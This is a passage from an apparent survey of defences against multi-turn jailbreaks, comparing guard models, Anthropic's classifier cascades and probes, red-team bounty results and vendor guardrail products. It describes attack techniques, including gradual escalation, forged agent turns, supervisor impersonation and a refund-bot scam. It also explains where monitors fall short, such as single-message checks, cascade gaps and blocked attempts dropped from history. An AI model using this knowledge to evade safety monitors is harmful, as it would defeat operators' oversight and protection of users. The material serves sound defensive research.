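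*Cognitive Firewall* also argues that merging several judgements into one score can dilute a single strong warning. THRD's tests don't support this for its history and reply signals. When the developers used the larger of the two weighted signals instead of combining them, slightly more attacks succeeded on both target models. It is also unknown how often the block-on-any-alarm rule raises false alarms in harmless multi-turn conversations, because the over-refusal test used only single prompts.

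### Attackers who know the defence

X-Teaming and Tempest react to what the target model writes, but their developers didn't build them to defeat THRD. An attacker who knows how a defence works is a harder test. According to *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), defences that looked strong on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could adapt to them.

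THRD's developers accept that attacks optimised against its instructions or its scoring could succeed more often. They also expect difficulty with attacks that spread their intent over many more turns. X-Teaming's conversations had at most seven turns, and THRD caught nearly all of them within three. The developers take this as a sign that current attack programs escalate in predictable ways. The best models of late 2026 could presumably plan a slower attack than the programs in these tests did.

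The *Cognitive Firewall* paper includes a small test of this kind. The developers wrote 20 attacks aimed at weaknesses in particular checks, and the defence stopped 18. This result is only a rough indication because there were so few attacks and the defence's own developers wrote them all.

They also tested their own version of THRD, with less encouraging results. It stopped all 50 Crescendo attacks, but 20% of the ActorAttack conversations and 40% of the human-written ones succeeded. It also refused 22% of 120 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Their version had no response evaluator and used constants set by hand, so they treat its results as a lower limit on what the design can do. The missing evaluator could matter a lot, since removing it from the original raised the success rate of X-Teaming attacks by 15 percentage points. Even so, the results suggest that the published rates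 may not carry over to other attacks or to another team's implementation.

### Session-level guards in the 2025 survey

In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues tested existing guard models on multi-turn attacks, and the results were much worse than THRD's. They used 600 fixed prompts from ActorAttack, which hides a goal behind a series of related questions, and ran X-Teaming live on 100 harmful instructions. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the reply the top score on a five-level harm scale. The table shows attack success for the three guards they class as session-level.

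| Guard | ActorAttack, Llama 3 8B | X-Teaming, Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack, Vicuna 13B | X-Teaming, Vicuna 13B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 22.7% | 91% | 23.8% | 96% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96% | 23.0% | 97% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95% | 16.5% | 93% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95% | 10.0% | 90% |

On Llama 3 8B, all three guards let through more than 10% of ActorAttack attempts. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best and roughly halved the rate. None of the guards made a clear difference against X-Teaming. Some rates were slightly higher than those of the undefended models, probably by chance, since each conversation counts for one percentage point and a live attack runs differently each time.

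Wang and colleagues conclude that session-level guards are very vulnerable to multi-turn attacks. But the guards they call session-level are exchange classifiers, which may have read only the latest input and reply. The results are therefore stronger evidence against checking exchanges with these guards than against judging the whole conversation.

The gap between these results and THRD's is still surprising. X-Teaming succeeded against Llama 3 8B in 95% to 96% of attempts with the survey's guards, but in only 1.59% with THRD. Without a defense, it succeeded at similar rates, 91% in the survey and 86.7% in THRD's test, so a weaker attack in THRD's test probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

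Access to history can't explain the difference either. THRD with only its turn-level assessor held X-Teaming's success rate to 33.30%, while WildGuard let through 96% of attacks when it checked only the user's input. Permanent refusal probably helped, but removing it from the complete system raised the success rate by less than 4 percentage points. THRD's assessor may be much stricter than WildGuard, or the two teams may have run the attack or judged success differently. Running both defences on the same attacks, with thresholds set so that they refuse the same share of harmless conversations, would show whether THRD's assessor is better at detecting attacks or only stricter.

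## Human red-teaming and production traffic: judging replies in context

Automated attackers are cheap to run but may miss weaknesses that a person with money at stake would find. The fullest public evidence on human attackers comes from Anthropic, which built four successive classifier systems to protect Claude between 2025 and January 2026. Paid red-teamers attacked each system, and Anthropic measured how much ordinary traffic each refused. The figures are good evidence that a judge can read replies in context at very low cost, but weaker evidence that the later systems were harder to break. They all concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than multi-turn attacks as such.

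### From two filters to an exchange classifier

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced a system with two filters. One read the user's input, and the other read only the reply and estimated after each token whether the complete reply would be harmful. Both were language models fine-tuned on examples that another model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. The training data included automatically generated multi-turn attacks.

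In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attacks on a prototype, none of the 405 invited participants got detailed answers to all ten test questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the team trained a more lenient version. That version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, while Claude alone refused 14%. The new version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

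Further testing exposed a weakness in this design, because some replies reveal harm only when read with their input. In the refund case, "Done, you'll have it by Friday" confirms an unauthorised payout when it answers "Great, go ahead with that", but it would be an ordinary answer to a question about a parcel. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this weakness.

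Attacks that exploit this weakness usually make the target model's answers worse. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two attacks is concerning because it suggests that attackers could find methods that degrade answers less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the filters with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone, then checks the reply in batches of tokens while the target model is still writing. Each check covers the new text and the conversation before it, and an alarm stops the reply partway. The classifier reuses stored intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reread everything for each batch. The amount of harmful text the user sees before an alarm depends on the batch size and on whether the software holds each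 batch until its check finishes.

The exchange classifier needed no special training. Anthropic took its standard input filter, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, and gave it the replies as well. That is encouraging for operators who already have a good input filter. But the old output filter was a smaller model, so some of the improvement may come from using a larger model to read replies. The larger model also made the new system 50% more expensive than the old one.

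### What a cascade costs

To reduce the compute needed, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a lightweight first stage escalates only suspicious exchanges to a stronger second stage. The first stage can flag a lot of harmless traffic without users noticing, because escalating an exchange doesn't mean refusing it.

Let the second stage cost 1 unit per exchange and the first stage f units, and let e be the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange incurs f, and only the escalated ones incur the further unit, so the average cost is

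f + e.

In Anthropic's cascade, f was about 1/3 and e about 10%. The average cost was therefore 0.333 + 0.100 = 0.433, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it (0.333/0.433).

By this arithmetic, the cascade reduces compute by a factor of 2.3 compared with sending everything to the second stage. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer second-stage model. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, which is lower than 2.3 perhaps because the published inputs are rounded.

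Escalating 5% of exchanges instead of 10% would reduce compute only from 0.433 to 0.383. Reducing the compute used by the first stage saves much more.

A cascade also limits detection, because the second stage reads only what the first stage flags. If each stage catches 95% of the attacks it reads and the stages' errors are independent, the cascade catches only about 90%. Anthropic therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of its internal red-teaming examples.

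### A probe with smoothed scores

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. For each token, the probe multiplies the target model's internal activations by learned weights and adds the results. The sum is a logit, a score that is 0 when the estimated probability of harm is 50% and rises with that probability.

A probe takes very little computation, because the target model has already produced the activations. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, an open model has 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on all layers needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

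A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages its logits over 16 tokens during training. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, one token scores 8, and the threshold is 0. The average over the window is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which is below the threshold. At least four of the 16 tokens would have to score 8 to raise the average above 0. In live use, the software instead keeps an exponential moving average, which adds a fraction of each new score to a shrunken copy of the old average, so it stores only one number between tokens.

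Training is also difficult because each label covers a complete exchange, and two exchanges can open with the same harmless words when only one of them may turn harmful. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to rate the shared opening at 50%. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token's error in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the smoothed logit and τ is a constant set to 1. Tokens with low scores then hardly count, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm would cut off a real reply. The same reasoning applies to gradual attacks, where the early turns of a harmful conversation are often harmless.

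On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe alone let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, almost as few as a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the external classifier tended to make different errors, so combining them worked better than using either alone. More attacks may have got through than these rates suggest, because an attack counted as stopped even if the alarm came after the harmful part of the reply.

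When the probe escalates an exchange, the software combines both logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier.

With a threshold of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give a final score of 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the reply continues. If the probe score is 3 instead, the final score is 0.30 and the reply stops. A low classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately high probe score but not a very high one.

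### Compute and refusals

The table compares the four systems. Compute is relative to the two-filter system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer at least six of eight test questions in substantial detail.

| System | Relative compute | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production refusal rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
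| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The last system's compute figure of 3.5 follows from the formula for average compute. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of traffic, so the average is about 0.055 instead of 0.433. This is 7.9 times lower, and dividing 27.8 by 7.9 gives 3.5. Anthropic puts the total at roughly 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

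The 5.5% escalation rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score real traffic without affecting users. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Of every 100,000 queries, the probe escalated about 5,500 and the complete system flagged about 50, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of the queries it received.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all queries. The figure therefore includes any correct refusals and is an upper limit on the rate of false refusals. It is also a rate per query, so if refusals were independent, about 1% of twenty-turn conversations would contain one. They probably cluster, so some biologists would see many refusals while most users would never see one.

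The announcement also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third relative to the 0.073% in the table, and the final system refused more than the two before it. These differences are small, and the earlier systems' rates come from their first week in production, so changes in traffic could explain them.

A monitor that uses little compute can still delay replies. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran a small probe on the same processors as a busy target model. Output fell by only 4.8%, but the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

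### Is the final system harder to break?

For each system, Anthropic asked red-teamers to find one strategy that would get the system to answer eight weapons-related questions. The maximum reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. A language model graded the answers. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Target model | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities |
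|---|---|---:|---:|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but the counts are small enough that the gap could be due to chance. Together the two systems had 15 vulnerabilities in 921,000 queries, 226,000 of which went to the exchange classifier. If the systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being the exchange classifier's, and the probability of it having two or fewer of the 15 would be about 0.25.

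The same test for the final system, with 1 vulnerability compared with 13, gives a p-value of about 0.15. A 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the separate filters' 0.0187. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a p-value of about 0.045. This is modest evidence that reading the input and reply together helps, and it is weaker than it looks because the test treats vulnerabilities as independent, when one skilled red-teamer may find several.

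The target model also changed between campaigns, from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5, though Cunningham and colleagues expect it to matter less than the classifiers. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones with their grading criteria, which should have made attacks easier. It also raised the rewards for attacks that answered every question and lowered them for partial successes. Red-teamers may therefore have had less reason to report an attack that answered six questions, although it would have counted as a serious vulnerability. Together, these changes could have either raised or lowered the number of serious vulnerabilities reported.

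The time needed to find an attack is no better as a measure. The final system's one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the shortest time for any of the other three systems. But the shortest of 13 times will usually be lower than a single time, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

Cunningham and colleagues use the rate of serious vulnerabilities as their main measure, but they also report universal jailbreaks, which in these tests are jailbreaks that get answers to all eight questions. Red-teamers found four against the separate filters, one against the exchange classifier and none against either cascade. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a result of zero depends on who is testing and with what tools. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a publication of the UK's AI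 Security Institute, reports that an automated attack later succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, and recommends monitoring for patterns across many interactions.

It makes sense to focus on universal jailbreaks when the risk is weapons, because a novice would need reliable answers to many questions. They are the wrong measure for the shop, which loses money if even one unauthorised refund goes through. Narrower attacks can have large consequences for frontier models too. In June 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that a bug bounty of over 1,000 hours had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. That same month, the US government ordered access to the model suspended over a jailbreak that Anthropic called "narrow" and "non-universal" (Willison, 2026).

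### What carries over to multi-turn attacks

Cunningham and colleagues don't break down their results by number of turns, so they give no detection rate for gradual or split attacks. The case for reading a reply with its input still applies to the refund conversation, and so does the cost formula. In long conversations, a probe has the further advantage of getting information about earlier turns without a separate model rereading them, because the target model's activations depend on everything it has read.

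That information may not be enough, however. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, separately tests detectors on synthetic multi-turn attacks that begin innocently and become openly malicious. The subject was cyberattacks, the target model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all detectors read only the input, not the new reply. The harmless conversations were designed to resemble attacks.

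| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 16.0% | 20.8% | 13.1% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |

Google's selected probe matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks but missed about twice as many multi-turn ones, although its training data included multi-turn conversations. The false alarm rates are imprecise because the percentages imply that the set had only 61 harmless conversations.

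The moving-average probe smooths scores in a similar way to Anthropic's. It missed few multi-turn attacks, but only by flagging three-quarters of the harmless conversations. Anthropic trained its probe differently and on all layers, so it may not have the same weakness. An operator should still test a probe on harmless conversations about the same subjects as the attacks, not just on general chat. As a first stage, a probe with this many false alarms would not refuse anyone by itself, but it would escalate so many conversations that the cascade would lose most of its savings.

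*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe's result is final when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges only the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than using either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. This supports Anthropic's finding that probes and language models work well together. The research informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but it did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

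A probe can also keep its own running memory, as DeepContext does. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI trained one on sessions, with a median length of about 19,000 tokens, in which an AI agent carries out computer tasks. They labelled each segment (a request, action or explanation) separately. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while Kimi K3, a general language model acting as judge, caught 72.7%. The team had set both detectors to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on over a million labelled segments, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one call per segment.

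The memory mainly helped the probe locate the harm within a session. The probe was about as good as the other leading designs at detecting whether a session contained any harm. Locating the harm matters because a system can then block the harmful turn and let a later refusal or harmless answer through.

Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Reflection's Beam model and estimated that the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But at least one attack would still have succeeded for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacks were recorded, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the probe.

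Costs also depend on what the policy covers. Few ordinary users ask about weapons, so Anthropic's probe could clear almost 95% of traffic. Nearly every conversation at the shop mentions refunds. If the shop's probe escalated half of them, the second stage would cost about nine times as much per exchange as it did in Anthropic's shadow deployment.

### Wider coverage in 2026

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to topics more common in ordinary use. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 lists classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less than a refusal would.

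The Hacker News gives the rate as under 5% of sessions, including correct detections. The earlier rate of 0.05% was per query, so the two are not directly comparable, but even with twenty independent queries in every session, it would affect only about 1% of sessions. Broader topics and deliberately cautious settings could easily explain a higher rate. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after the suspension, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the technique behind the suspension in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and does not show how the classifier handles new ones.

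Anthropic also uses the target model itself to judge whole conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software adds a short instruction after each reply, and Claude returns a brief safety assessment of the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory. At a 1% false positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count attacks that both missed. The assessment also comes after the reply, too late to stop a harmful answer. A separate Anthropic product for business customers targets misuse spread over many requests. *Anthropic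 Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) covered its public beta.

None of these measurements cover traffic that never reaches a judge. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, because a setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 later reviewed the human messages for Anthropic and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming.

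Software errors can also stop a correct verdict from taking full effect. During the 2025 red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a bug that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had raised an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues recommend testing the system end to end because a bug in the surrounding software can be as effective as a jailbreak.

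## Deployed products: what documentation and operators report

Several companies sell or run judges that read more than one turn. Their documentation and their engineers' accounts show how operators set up these judges and what they use them for. These sources are much weaker evidence of how many attacks get through, because they come from the companies that sell or run the judges, and few companies besides Anthropic publish error rates from live traffic.

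### One conversation through OpenAI's Guardrails library

OpenAI Guardrails is a software library that adds configurable checks to chat model calls. One check, described in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, has four settings and uses a second model to judge whether the user is trying to manipulate the chat model into breaking its rules.

| Setting | Value in OpenAI's example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
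| model | GPT-4.1 mini | Which model acts as the judge |
| max_turns | 10 | How many recent turns the judge reads |
| confidence_threshold | 0.7 | The lowest confidence that triggers the guardrail |
| include_reasoning | off | Whether the judge also explains its verdict |

Suppose the shop uses these values. When the customer writes "Great, go ahead with that", the library sends GPT-4.1 mini this message and the four earlier turns. The judge returns a flag and a confidence of, say, 0.85. That is above the 0.7 threshold, so the library raises an exception and the shop's software shows a refusal. At a confidence of 0.6, the conversation would have continued.

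With max_turns set to 1, the judge would receive only those five words. Ten turns are enough for this attack, but not for refund claims whose parts are spaced further apart. OpenAI doesn't define "turn" here. If each message counts as a turn, ten turns cover only five exchanges.

The judge may also not have the rule the customer is trying to get around, because none of the four settings holds the shop's policy. Unless the $50 limit comes up in the text the judge receives, it has to infer from the customer's behaviour that something is wrong. It also checks for manipulation, not for harmful content in general. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* gives a blunt request for dangerous instructions as an example of what this check should leave to a separate moderation filter.

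OpenAI recommends starting with a confidence threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the check blocks too many harmless but edgy messages, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. Smaller models may need higher thresholds because their confidence scores are noisier. OpenAI's benchmark of 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks, suggests this tuning may do little for the default judge.

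| Judge | AUC | Attacks caught when flagging 1% of harmless conversations |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.999 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 0.994 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0.928 | 0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.813 | 0% |

GPT-4.1 mini can still detect most attacks, despite the 0% figure. At 90% recall, its precision was 96.8%, which works out to about 60 of the 2,000 harmless conversations flagged, or 3%. Precision was the same at 80% recall, so a stricter threshold apparently didn't help. The model probably gives the same few confidence values repeatedly, which leaves no threshold between flagging 3% of harmless conversations and flagging nothing. At 95% recall, precision fell to 50%, the share of attacks in the sample, so an operator who wanted that recall would have to flag practically every conversation.

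Real traffic would probably produce more false alarms. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmless conversations, each five turns long, from prompts that were neither harmful nor adversarial. As Sheta and Masoudi found with their gradient detector, a threshold that works on model-written chats can flag most real ones. Three-quarters of the attacks in the pool came from one collection. All four judges are well behind the best models of late 2026.

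In OpenAI's tests, omitting the judge's written reasoning cut the median delay by 40% on average, but it also leaves the shop's staff without an explanation when a customer complains. The JavaScript version returns the exact text sent to the judge, so staff can still check what the verdict was based on.

OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives jailbreak detection as an example of a check that runs in parallel with the target model. If the check hits an error, for instance because the operator misspelled the judge's name, the library lets the conversation continue by default. A strict mode raises an error instead.

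OpenAI also advises operators to add a message to the history only after it has passed the checks. Otherwise the target model would receive the blocked message again on every later turn. However, if the judge uses the same history, its input also omits earlier blocked attempts, so a customer could reword the payout request five times and each attempt would look like the first.

### Repeat offenders at Airbnb

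Airbnb also deletes blocked messages from the history, but its enforcement accounts for repeated attempts. Weiping Peng, an Airbnb engineer, outlines the system in the abstract of a QCon San Francisco talk, *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026). The assistant serves millions of customers, retains conversation history and can trigger actions on customers' accounts, and Peng argues that content moderation alone can't protect such a system.

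Airbnb's software strips out tricks such as unusual encodings before any model reads a message. Fine-tuned classifiers then check both the user's message and the assistant's draft reply for jailbreaks, injected instructions and harmful content. Enforcement recognises repeat offenders instead of treating each request in isolation. This is a form of memory across turns, but it doesn't require the classifiers to read the whole conversation, and the abstract doesn't specify whether they do.

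Counting offences can make a defence more lenient as well as stricter. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, its errors are independent, and a customer sends 50 harmless messages. The customer would have a 39% chance of losing the account if one flag closed it, but a 1.4% chance if it took three. The operator can still refuse each flagged message in the meantime. The benefit shrinks if the errors cluster, because a customer with an unusual but legitimate problem may set off the same false alarm three times.

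Peng also describes how Airbnb tested its guardrails before letting them block messages. A language model labelled production traffic, and the team ran candidate configurations on live messages without enforcing their verdicts. One of these shadow runs revealed a configuration that would have blocked too many legitimate messages, which is evidence that offline tests aren't enough. The abstract gives no rates for false alarms or missed attacks. If an attack fools both the labelling model and the classifiers, it also won't be counted as a miss.

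### Checking a caller's claims at Parloa

Parloa sells AI agents that handle customer calls. Its guard addresses callers who lie about what happened earlier in the call, a narrower problem than gradual escalation. *Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes tests of an agent for debt collection and payments. Testers got past the existing filters by claiming that the agent had already verified them, sometimes writing fake agent replies into their own messages. They also posed as supervisors.

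Both existing filters read one message at a time. A caller can say that a supervisor has already verified them, and then ask for the Social Security number on file, without using any suspicious words. The request is a violation only because no verification took place, and a filter needs the call history to detect that.

Parloa therefore added a guard model that reads the full conversation at every turn. The software marks the agent's replies and system events as trusted and everything the caller said as untrusted, and it separately marks the message under review. It also neutralises characters that callers could use to forge these markers. The guard can then look for a trusted event that supports the caller's claim. The format with trust markers improved detection of role switching, such as posing as a supervisor, by 11.6 percentage points over a plain data format.

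Parloa made two other changes to the input. When the guard received the transcript as a live chat, it sometimes acted as the agent instead of judging it. Putting the instructions and transcript into a single message stopped this and cut spurious triggers of the content filter by 71%. Parloa also replaced the raw output of the agent's tools with short summaries, such as a note that the agent had called the verification tool. This removed about 40% of the tokens and gave attackers less material to imitate.

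The trust markers record who wrote a piece of text, not whether it is true. In the refund attack, the customer persuades the bot to write the approval note, and Parloa's format would mark that note as trusted. A guard could mistake the note for real approval unless the guard's instructions require a system event, such as a supervisor's entry in the refund tool. The method therefore works best against false claims about events that the software records.

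Few vendors give error rates, but Luque Pérez does so for Parloa's guard. On 1,803 labelled conversations that Parloa held back for testing, the guard had a recall of 91.2% and a precision of 97.4%, and it passed 95.3% of legitimate callers. It therefore wrongly flagged about one legitimate caller in 21, though Luque Pérez presents this result as adding no friction. The three rates imply that about two-thirds of the test conversations were attacks. If only one real call in 100 were an attack, precision would fall to about 16%.

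Detection was lowest for role switching, at 88.8%. The callers the guard missed mostly claimed, in ordinary language, that the system had already done something, which is close to the problem Parloa set out to solve. Parloa built its own test, starting from 235 handwritten scenarios, because general safety datasets might treat a caller who reads out a Social Security number as a violation. Callers in this business do that to identify themselves, so the guard has to distinguish giving such information from asking for it.

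Mistral Small scored higher in early tests, but Parloa chose GPT-4.1 mini as its judge because Mistral Small wasn't available on the reserved computing capacity Parloa uses. Unlike OpenAI's library in its default mode, Parloa's guard fails closed, so it blocks the response if three attempts produce no clear verdict.

### What the cloud providers' guards read

Many operators use a guard service from their cloud provider instead of building a judge. These services differ in how much of the conversation they read, and some changed during 2026.

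Microsoft was early to filter across turns. Its researchers discovered Crescendo, and in April 2024 the company described changes to its own products, including the Copilot assistants. It adapted its input filters to read the entire earlier conversation, and reported that giving existing detectors this longer text, without improving them, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". It also deployed AI Watchdog, a separate detection system trained on examples of attacks.

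Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama Guard 3 on machine-written attacks. The results may differ because the detectors did. But Microsoft published neither attack success rates nor false refusal rates, so its detectors could have stopped more attacks partly by flagging more conversations overall, including harmless ones.

The filters Microsoft now offers other developers appear to check less of a conversation. Microsoft states in its documentation for the classic version of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, that the harm filters and Prompt Shields check the latest user content in a chat request. Prompt Shields is its detector for jailbreaks and injected instructions. Microsoft's list of user attacks for Prompt Shields includes role play, encoded text and fake conversation turns written into one message, but not gradual escalation over real turns. This may help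 explain why Azure Prompt Shield caught only 11% of the attacks in Albrethsen and colleagues' benchmark. Copilot is a separate product, so none of this shows that Microsoft dropped the 2024 filter from it.

According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the company's guard service inspects each prompt and each response independently and doesn't track conversation history.

A language model judge doesn't solve the problem of multi-turn attacks if it sees only one message at a time. Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails* describes an input judge that scores each user message out of 100, using weighted criteria for injected instructions, jailbreaks and relevance. The software blocks messages that score below a pass mark. It runs the judge only once per unique message, to avoid repeating work while an agent reasons through several steps. If that rule applies across a whole conversation, the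 judge would check "yes, go ahead" only the first time a customer writes it, even if the second "yes, go ahead" approves something different.

Amazon's service, Bedrock Guardrails, leaves more of the choice to the operator. According to AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail assesses all the messages in a request by default, but once the operator marks any message for assessment, most filters skip everything unmarked. AWS suggests this as a way to check only the most recent message, but those filters then can't take the earlier conversation into account. Even when the guardrail assesses every message, its filters may not relate them to each other, which is necessary for detecting escalation. The guardrail also doesn't evaluate the details of tool calls, so it would not check the $120 in the refund bot's payment instruction.

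AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) describes an interface, added in June 2026, that lets developers run individual checks, including separate ones for jailbreaks and injected instructions. According to AWS's *Concepts*, a request can contain a sequence of messages, and the checks return only scores, so the developer's software decides whether to block. An operator could therefore apply a calibrated halting rule to these scores.

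Amazon previewed "stateful guardrails" on 29 November 2026, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). The developer's software supplies the system prompt and the earlier turns, and the service selects the parts that matter for the current turn. One check looks for attacks spread over several turns or hidden in tool results. Another examines prompts and tool calls for security threats, and the developer's software can then stop the call, ask the user to confirm it or log it.

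Amazon also intends the history to reduce false alarms. An instruction to ignore generated files can resemble an attack, but it is routine in a session with a coding agent. Selecting context could limit the dilution that Chen and colleagues measured, if the selection keeps the turns that reveal the attack. Only approved customers in two US regions have access so far, and Amazon gave no detection or false alarm rates in its announcement.

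## How much delay a judge adds to each turn

A judge that has to finish before the user sees anything slows down every turn, and nearly all of those turns belong to honest users. Published delays range from 19 milliseconds (ms) a turn for DeepContext to 22 seconds for THRD. Hardware explains some of the difference, but much of it comes from how much text the judge writes before its verdict. An operator can hide part of the delay by running the judge while the target model writes its reply, but this helps much less if the judge also has to read that reply.

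### Where the time goes in one call

Suppose the shop rents its judge from a cloud provider. When the customer writes "Great, go ahead with that", the wait for a verdict has four parts:

delay = network + queue + (input tokens ÷ reading speed) + (output tokens × writing time per token).

Network time is how long data takes to travel to the provider's servers and back, and the queue is the wait for a free processor. A language model reads quickly because it can process many input tokens at once, but it writes slowly because it produces one token at a time and has to run again for each.

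In an example with invented figures, the network takes 60 ms and the queue takes 40 ms. The judge reads 1,500 tokens at 10,000 tokens per second and writes a five-token verdict at 10 ms per token. The total delay is 60 + 40 + 150 + 50 = 300 ms. If the judge first writes 150 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to 1,800 ms.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) found the same pattern in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. Their guard, LR-Guard, reached a verdict on a single prompt in 70 ms on an H100, a fast data-centre processor. It took 505 ms when it also wrote a short structured answer with the label and the offending phrases. The older guard they used to train it writes out its reasoning before reaching a verdict, and took 9,360 ms.

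Busy servers often process several requests together, which can make a published delay misleading. LR-Guard took 70 ms for a prompt on its own and 25 ms per prompt in batches of 50. The 25 ms is the time for the whole batch divided by 50, so if all the verdicts arrive together, each user waits about 1.2 seconds. Batching nearly triples the number of prompts the server handles per second but makes each user wait longer.

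### Blocking and concurrent checks

Let J be the time the judge takes to reach a verdict, and T the target model's time to first token, which is the wait before the first piece of the reply. With a blocking check on the user's message, the target model starts only after the verdict, so the user waits J + T. With a concurrent check, both models start together and the software holds back the reply until the verdict arrives, so the user waits for the longer of J and T.

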